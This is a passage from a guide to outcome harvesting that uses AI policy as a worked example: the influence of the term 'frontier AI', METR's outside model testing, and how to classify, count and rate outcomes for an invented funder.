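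AI researchers borrowed the idea openly. In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek suggested that developers of the riskiest models might have to make a safety case to a regulator, and compared this to the rules for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an engineering article on how to develop safety cases, along with two papers on safety cases for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also began publishing on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers wrote a template for one kind of safety case with Jonas Schuett of GovAI, who also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In September 2026 OpenAI published a text on safety cases for training.

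OpenAI's staff could have taken the term from any of the earlier users, or someone could have brought it from a previous job in aviation or nuclear power. It did not necessarily pass from the oil industry through researchers and the institute to OpenAI. The phrase alone is therefore almost no evidence of who influenced OpenAI, and the twenty matching words are much stronger evidence about the British taskforce.

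Features that AI researchers added to safety cases are better evidence of influence. For example, *Safety cases: How to justify the safety of advanced AI systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the possible arguments into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, strong enough controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted although it is capable of causing harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last type wouldn't apply to an oil company's safety case. If an AI company organised its safety cases under these four headings, it probably drew on this paper or on later work based on it. If it required only a hazard analysis and an independent review, ordinary safety engineering would explain that equally well.

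The harvester should also change the claim, because no AI researcher can claim to have originated safety cases, but one could have persuaded a company to start using them. To count that as an outcome, the harvester needs to know whether OpenAI's text created a rule that staff must finish a safety case before a training run begins, and whether anybody can stop the run if the case is weak. If not, OpenAI has adopted a term without binding itself to do anything. Even a strict company rule would fall outside the invented board's second question, though a harvester could still record it as a change in the company's policy.

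### Why the European Union used another term

A harvest that covered only the use of "frontier AI" in California and New York would overstate the paper's influence. The list of expected changes that did not happen should therefore include cases where lawmakers chose other words.

| Text | Term | Computing threshold | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Yes |
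| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model | Above 10^26 | Yes |
| US executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Above 10^26 | Yes, until 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Above 10^25 | Yes |
| UK summit, 2023 | Frontier AI | None | No |

The EU's choice is the most instructive because its Act covers many of the same models. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts did not deal with foundation models. But by December 2022, the EU member states had agreed on a negotiating position with rules for "general purpose AI". In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they were avoiding "general-purpose AI" because the EU and others already used it in legislation. In their blog post, they asked whether the EU could adapt its Act to frontier AI.

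European negotiators thus had a working term before the paper appeared, and the paper used a different one partly to avoid confusion with it. When the negotiators needed a name for the most powerful models in December 2023, they could add a category to their existing term. "Systemic risk" was also familiar from the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. This is the simplest explanation that fits the dates. A harvester should check it with the negotiators, who may also have considered "frontier" and rejected it for a reason that doesn't appear in the published drafts.

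The Act still contains the idea of a frontier. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Six weeks before the negotiators reached their deal, the British government had published almost the same comparison for its summit. The negotiators might have borrowed it, they and the British might both have used the Frontier Model Forum's definition, or the likeness might be a coincidence, since there are few ways to describe the most advanced models.

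The harvester should record the EU as a case in which the authors' term did not enter the law, and note the resemblance separately. Counting the Act as a success for the authors because it resembles their idea would make the claim almost impossible to disprove, since nearly any law on powerful AI models will resemble that idea to some degree.

### The dispute over "frontier"

Not everyone thinks the term's entry into law was good for policy, though the harvest has so far treated it as something the authors would welcome. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because Americans have used the idea of a frontier to justify imperialism and exploitation and could do so again with AI.

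Stilgoe objected that the British government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda. He thought the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary and that people's actual hopes and fears about AI were missing. Making Science Public also quotes Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, who argues that such risks distract from inaccurate and prejudiced systems already in use in policing, justice and job interviews. The term can also suit large developers by presenting their products as the most advanced in the world. Officials who accept that description will naturally turn to those companies for advice.

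Defenders reply that policymakers need a name for the most advanced models, because these can be dangerous in ways that others aren't. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the term very helpful for work on those models but warns that governance should not focus on them alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considered the summit's focus understandable but added that policymakers should not neglect traditional AI systems. According to Anderljung and colleagues, regulation of frontier AI would fall on a handful of rich companies and leave other developers almost untouched, which does not seem to favour the rich companies.

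Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may also protect those companies from competitors. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a licensing system could concentrate power in the companies with licences. Anderljung and Korinek therefore want governments to subsidise smaller developers and to use competition law against abuses of market power.

The texts compared here support part of Stilgoe's objection. He was wrong that OpenAI coined the term, but the summit's definition does resemble the companies' own. The officials behind the summit and a parallel G7 process also presented frontier AI as a turning point in history, according to the European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*. California's law is harder to describe as a gift to the industry, because its main duties apply to the largest developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*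 describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into accountability that the state can enforce.

A harvester can finish the outcome statement on Senate Bill 53 without settling this dispute. Supporters and critics can agree on what the law requires and when the governor signed it. They disagree about its significance, so the statement should include a note from each side, naming the person or group that holds the view. A supporter might write that the state can now penalise a large company for failing to publish its safety rules. A critic might write that the law does nothing about biased hiring software, which usually takes far less computing power to train.

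The form for independent informants should ask about significance in a separate question, so that the harvester doesn't mistake an opinion about the law for doubt about the facts.

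## Analysing the outcomes and using them in decisions

After the checks, the harvester has a set of finished statements, each about a separate change. To answer the harvest users' questions, the harvester classifies the statements, looks for patterns and works out what they mean.

### Classifying the statements

The categories used to sort outcomes depend mainly on the questions the harvest is meant to answer. If managers want to know whether three years of outcomes show progress towards their objectives, Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest sorting the outcomes by objective, country or region, and year. For the invented funder, five categories would be enough: the social actor, the type of change, the date, whether the change agent intended the change, and which question the outcome helps to answer.

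The harvester should record both the date a law was signed and the date its duties begin, since in Illinois these are about two years apart. To judge whether a change was intended, the harvester should use a plan that the change agent wrote beforehand, because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they meant a good result.

A dozen statements fit in a simple table, with objectives down the side and years across the top. The brief also describes an analysis of 17 outcomes on women's inheritance rights in one African country. The harvester arranged them by year and by type: changes in policy, changes in practice, and changes that helped to bring about either. Readers could then follow the order of events, which is hard to do from a list.

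The harvester needs a database if there are more than a few dozen outcomes or several ways of classifying them. A spreadsheet may be enough, but it should have one sheet for outcomes and another for contributions. A law that four grantees worked on then has one row in the outcomes sheet and four in the contributions sheet.

### Two large harvests

The 2011 harvest for the UN Trust Fund to End Violence against Women needed a database more than most harvests do. Its three evaluators collected 653 outcomes from 61 grantees and used about three dozen variables in the analysis. If they recorded every variable for every outcome, the database held more than 23,000 entries. Wilson-Grau and Britt report that the evaluators used the fund's strategy and their own expertise to interpret the outcomes, but do not report the evaluators' conclusions.

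More is known about the results of the Oxfam Novib harvest, by Majot, Richert and Wilson-Grau. According to Causal Map, which compared three published harvests, Oxfam Novib asked how far its grantees had achieved outcomes and contributed to changes in policy and practice. It also asked whether the programme had responded well to a changing world, whether the grantees had added value to Oxfam's campaigns, and how the programme had helped the grantees. The evaluators usually needed two or three rounds of letters to agree on each grantee's statements. They budgeted an average of 11.5 hours per grantee, and some grantees spent two to four times as long on the work as the evaluators did. The invented design's six hours per grantee would not be enough for descriptions this detailed.

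The evaluators tried to check every other outcome, 112 in all, but could not reach an informant for 46 of them. Of the remaining 66, informants fully confirmed 30, partly confirmed 21, gave mixed answers on 12 and disagreed with three. Causal Map points out that the grantees had nominated the informants, so the small number of disagreements could mean that the statements were accurate or that the informants were too friendly.

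Published accounts differ on the size of this harvest. The brief reports nearly 200 outcomes from 30 grantees, while BetterEvaluation reports more than 300 from 111 countries and says the programme supported 38 grantees. If the 112 outcomes were every other one in the harvest, the total was about 224, which is closer to the brief's figure but doesn't match either. The counts may come from different stages, such as before and after the evaluators dropped weak statements. Until someone checks the evaluation's annexes, anyone who cites the harvest should give both figures.

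### The AI outcomes in one table

The two worked harvests produced eight outcome statements. The example assumes that METR was one of the invented funder's testing grantees and that the paper on frontier AI came from one of its policy grantees. The table classifies the statements by the funder's two questions, the first about outside red-teaming and the second about research terms in binding texts.

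| Statement | Date | Social actor | Type of change | Question | Evidence of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test of GPT-4 | By March 2023 | OpenAI | Practice, one instance | 1 | Carried out the test; may have influenced which risks OpenAI tested for |
| 2. White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven companies | Public statement | 1 | Weak for the mention of self-replication; none for outside testing |
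| 3. Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Public statement | 1 | None for red-teaming |
| 4. Eleven joint evaluations | August 2024 to September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Repeated practice | 1 | Carried out the evaluations; several rival explanations for the companies' agreement |
| 5. European code of practice | July 2025 | European Union | Voluntary written rule | 1, if a company changes its testing | None yet |
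| 6. Illinois audit law | July 2026 | Illinois legislature and governor | Binding rule | Possibly 2 | None |
| 7. Test of OpenAI's monitoring | By October 2026 | OpenAI | Practice, one instance | 1 | Plausible, with strong rival explanations |
| 8. California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | California legislature and governor | Binding rule | 2 | None documented |

The table has no column for intention because filling one in would require the grantees' own plans. It also still needs statements on New York's RAISE Act and on the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026. Statement 6 came from the red-teaming harvest, but the law it describes requires audits of compliance, so the statement belongs under the second question if the law's duties depend on the term "frontier".

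OpenAI and Anthropic went from occasional pilots to repeated evaluations with an outside tester, and OpenAI also allowed a test of its monitoring system. Many more companies promised outside testing than appear in METR's record as having done it. METR contributed by doing the testing, but the records don't show that it persuaded any company to let outside testers in.

On the second question, the term "frontier model" entered binding law in California and New York, but no public record shows that the paper's authors brought this about. The strongest evidence of their influence is for the British taskforce's definition, which falls outside the funder's question because the definition imposed no duties.

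This gives the board some reason to renew its support for outside testing, if it values access for its own sake. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so somebody else has to pay for its staff. But the board wouldn't know whether a test had ever changed a release, whether other testers would have stepped in without the grants, or how the other five testing organisations had done.

The board shouldn't drop policy research because of this table either. Seven of the eight statements come from the testing harvest, but that harvest tracked an organisation for almost four years, while the other tracked the terms in a research paper. The first interview with a drafter could also provide the missing evidence about California.

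### Why counts mislead

The number of statements depends partly on how the harvester divides events. Statement 4 covers eleven evaluations. If each had its own statement, the table would have 18 rows instead of eight, 17 of them from the testing harvest, even though the companies would have done nothing more. Combining events can also distort the picture. Statement 3, for example, covers sixteen companies in a single row.

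Counts also give a trivial change the same weight as an important one. A sentence about outside testers added to a company's system card counts as one outcome, as does a new state law. Counts depend on the instructions given to sources as well. Oxfam Novib's evaluators said their outcomes were selected from those each grantee considered among its ten most significant, and they urged caution in comparing numbers. A grantee with 40 outcomes could therefore have looked much like one with ten.

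When several grantees work on the same law, a funder who adds up their reports will count it more than once. Suppose three policy grantees report these outcomes:

| | Grantee A | Grantee B | Grantee C | Separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same state law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same company policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcomes nobody else claims | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **7** |

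The grantees have made ten claims about seven outcomes. If their grants total $2.1 million, the cost per outcome is $300,000, but counting each claim as a separate outcome would make it look like $210,000. Crediting each grantee with a third of the law, and B and C with half of the company policy each, would correct the total but assume without evidence that they contributed equally. The harvester should count each shared outcome once and describe each grantee's part in it separately.

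Even a correct total of seven outcomes could be most of what the grantees achieved or a small part of it, because the harvester searched for outcomes instead of sampling from a known number of them. Causal Map therefore wants every figure from a harvest to be labelled as covering only the outcomes the harvester found.

### Rating significance

Rating outcomes can separate important ones from minor ones, but only if users agree on what makes an outcome important. The Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *The significance of outcomes in outcome harvesting* (2021) calls significance a value judgement and recommends agreeing on the criteria before collecting data. These criteria could include the size of the change or its place in the programme's theory of change.

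Barbara Klugman, one of the evaluators who developed the method with Wilson-Grau, warns in *Significance of outcomes* that the rating is sometimes redundant. If a client cares most about changes in policy, every policy change will get the top rating, so the rating only repeats the type of change. Another of her clients also wanted policy changes in the long run, but its priority that year was to get farmers to organise and speak for themselves. Its most significant outcomes were therefore farmers' groups starting to campaign.

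Klugman was exploring three levels from outcome mapping for WIEGO, a client whose programmes support informal workers. An outcome the organisation would "expect to see" lies just beyond its direct control and should follow if it does its work well. One it would "like to see" is very significant, and one it would "love to see" is extremely significant and depends on many other people. Each programme applies the levels to its own goals, so a new network of workers and a change in national statistics can both reach the top level.

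The invented board could do the same for outside testing. It might expect to see a company give a tester access, like to see the company adopt a written rule requiring such tests, and love to see it delay or change a release because of the results. Statements 1, 4 and 7 are all on the first level of this scale. A critic of outside evaluation might call the same outcomes worthless or harmful, so the report should state whose scale it uses.

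Evaluators can also decline to judge significance. The evaluators who assessed the work of NIMD, a Dutch organisation, in Mali, Mozambique, Tunisia and Colombia wrote that they could not draw conclusions about significance. They had assessed progress towards the programmes' objectives but not the merit or value of the changes.

### Rating contribution

Contribution is harder to rate, because a number can look like a measured share of the credit. In a harvest of ActionAid Denmark's work on tax justice, the people being evaluated rated their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage. Causal Map reports that most of them claimed more than 60 per cent of the credit, with ratings of 80 per cent for 19 outcomes and 90 per cent for three. Where there was little documentation, the evaluator lowered the figure. Outside informants, nominated by the people who had rated themselves, then rated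 18 of the outcomes. They gave a lower figure for only three, though in one case it was 50 per cent instead of the 90 claimed.

These percentages can't be shares of a whole. If three organisations each sincerely rated their contribution to the same law at 80 per cent, the total would be 240 per cent. A law often needs both a sponsor and a majority, and nobody can say what fraction of it came from each. It is safer to rate the evidence in words, such as "documented", "plausible" or "none found", and let readers look up the reasons.

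### Checking whether raters agree

Two people should rate the same statements separately, ideally without knowing which grantee each statement belongs to. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of statements they rate the same. But if nearly all the statements get the same rating, two careless raters will agree most of the time by chance.

Suppose two raters sort 40 outcomes into "major" and "minor". Both call 30 of them major and two of them minor, and they disagree about the other eight, with each rater calling four of these major. They agree on 32 out of 40, or 80 per cent. Each has called 34 outcomes major and six minor, so if they had assigned those labels at random they would still have agreed on about 74.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

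kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.22 is poor despite the 80 per cent agreement. High agreement with a low kappa can easily occur in a harvest because people tend to report their bigger successes. In the ActionAid harvest, only 6 per cent of outcomes were rated "minor". For a scale with three or more ordered levels, weighted kappa counts "small" against "large" as a worse disagreement than "small" against "medium".

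If agreement is low, the raters should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the criteria and try again on statements they haven't yet rated. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right, because two employees of the same funder may share a blind spot.

### Why the ratings should not be multiplied

The rating levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. "Large" is more than "medium", but nobody has established how much more. Giving each level a number and multiplying significance by contribution is therefore an unreliable way to combine the ratings.

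An outcome with large significance and a small contribution can rank above or below one that is medium on both, depending on the numbers assigned to the levels. If small, medium and large are worth 1, 2 and 3, the first outcome scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the second scores 2 × 2 = 4. If large is worth 5 instead, the first scores 5 × 1 = 5 and ranks higher, though its ratings haven't changed. Both sets of numbers respect the order of the levels, so the ratings don't determine which ranking is correct.

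The harvester should show the two ratings side by side. Readers can then see that one outcome is stronger than another if it rates higher on one scale and no lower on the other. If each outcome rates higher on a different scale, the users have to decide which scale they care about more.

### Comparing research agendas

Some fields of research produce visible results much sooner than others. The number of outcomes in a harvest is therefore a bad guide for a funder choosing between whole fields, such as legal thresholds for AI models and the monitoring of AI agents.

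Suppose two agendas each do enough work every year to bring about two outcomes of equal importance. The first agenda's outcomes take one year to appear and the second's take four. A harvest at the end of the fifth year will find eight outcomes from the first agenda, from work done in years one to four. It will find only two from the second, from work done in year one. The first agenda will seem four times as productive, even though the two are equally productive.

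Differences in visibility add to the problem. Legislatures publish their laws, so a harvester can find a new legal threshold in an afternoon, but a company may change how it monitors its own agents without telling anyone. Some successful work also produces hardly any outcomes until someone needs it. For example, a method for detecting deception in a model could go unused for years and then become important to one company's decision.

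There is a reasonable argument for favouring faster work, because AI is developing quickly and a result that arrives after the important decisions is worth less. But the argument depends on when those decisions will be made and how much the slower research would improve them, which a count of past outcomes can't establish. A funder that rewards high counts will also encourage researchers to seek quick mentions in policy documents.

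The board can still fairly compare testing organisations that approached the same companies, had similar budgets and had the same length of time to get results, provided that the harvester searched equally hard for each. It can also compare an organisation's outcomes with the changes the organisation expected, and compare how changes came about in different fields, for instance whether companies responded more often to private meetings or to published papers. For slower work, the harvester can report early steps, such as a company assigning staff to try out a method, but shouldn't compare a count of these steps with a count of laws.

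### Cost-effectiveness

A harvest alone can't show which work gives the best value for money. The gender equity team in the brief, for example, got little credit because it mostly supported other teams. If, hypothetically, it cost €200,000 and had two outcomes, while another team cost €600,000 and had twelve, the gender team would look half as efficient, at €100,000 per outcome compared with €50,000.

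Now suppose the gender team had helped with eight of the other team's twelve outcomes. If we count every outcome it contributed to, it had ten at €20,000 each and looks far more efficient than the other team. This change comes only from the filing rule, and the second method counts eight outcomes twice, so neither figure is suitable for setting a budget. Wilson-Grau and Britt's harvester suggested that the organisation discuss how to assess a team that works across all the others.

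A proper estimate would need at least three more things. The evaluator would have to find the full cost of the work, including other donors' money and unpaid allies' time, and estimate what would have happened without the grant. The outcomes would also need a common measure of value, because some bring more benefit than others. For most AI safety work, an outcome's value depends on how much it reduces the chance of a harm that may never occur, and people disagree enormously about the size of that reduction. A harvest can help identify which outcomes are worth this extra analysis.

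### Repeating the harvest

A statement that is true when the harvester writes it can be out of date a year later. For example, a harvest in 2024 could have included President Biden's executive order on AI and Anthropic's pledge to pause, neither of which is still in force.

Wilson-Grau and Britt allow programmes to collect outcomes often and to check or interpret them less often. A repeated harvest should also revisit earlier outcome statements. The harvester keeps the original text, because the change did happen, and adds a dated note on whether the change has lasted, grown, weakened or been reversed. A reversal needs its own outcome statement that says who contributed to it. For statement 7, the next harvester would ask whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses the testers found and whether it had invited them back.

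These rechecks also show users what share of the original outcomes has lasted. If the first harvest found 40 outcomes and a year later 26 are still in place, six have been reversed and nobody can establish what happened to the other eight, then between 65 and 85 per cent have lasted. New outcomes are harder to compare from one harvest to the next. According to Causal Map, the ActionAid report warned that most of its outcomes were recent and that a first harvest tends to include large ones, so a second harvest with fewer large outcomes doesn't necessarily mean the programme is doing worse.

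### Points for discussion

When the findings are ready, the harvester helps the users to apply them. Wilson-Grau and Britt say that harvesters can propose points for discussion but can rarely recommend actions. A funder also has to consider its finances, legal duties, public reputation and ethics, and much of the information involved is confidential. The invented evaluator could find excellent outcomes from a grantee without knowing that the grantee was about to lose its director. The evaluators of ActionAid's work gave the same reason for making no recommendations.

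A board that has paid for a harvest may find this frustrating, and an evaluator can hide behind it to avoid an awkward conclusion. The points for discussion should therefore be specific enough to affect the decision. "The board may wish to reflect on its strategy" is useless. The invented evaluator could instead put these to the board:

- METR's joint evaluations covered only two companies' models. Should new grants pay for more tests at those companies, or for attempts to get access to others?
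- No public record used in the harvest shows that a test changed a release. Would the board renew the testing grants if interviews confirmed that none had?
- The policy work influenced a British definition that created no legal duty. Does the board still want to count only binding texts?

The evaluator can also explain how the evidence bears on each of the board's possible aims. If the board cares mainly about changed releases, the current evidence is too weak to justify a long renewal, and a one-year grant would leave time for the interviews. If it wants to keep skilled testers available for when companies agree to act on their results, the record of repeated evaluations is more relevant. The board has to choose between these aims and should record its reasons in the minutes so that the next harvester can check whether they still hold.
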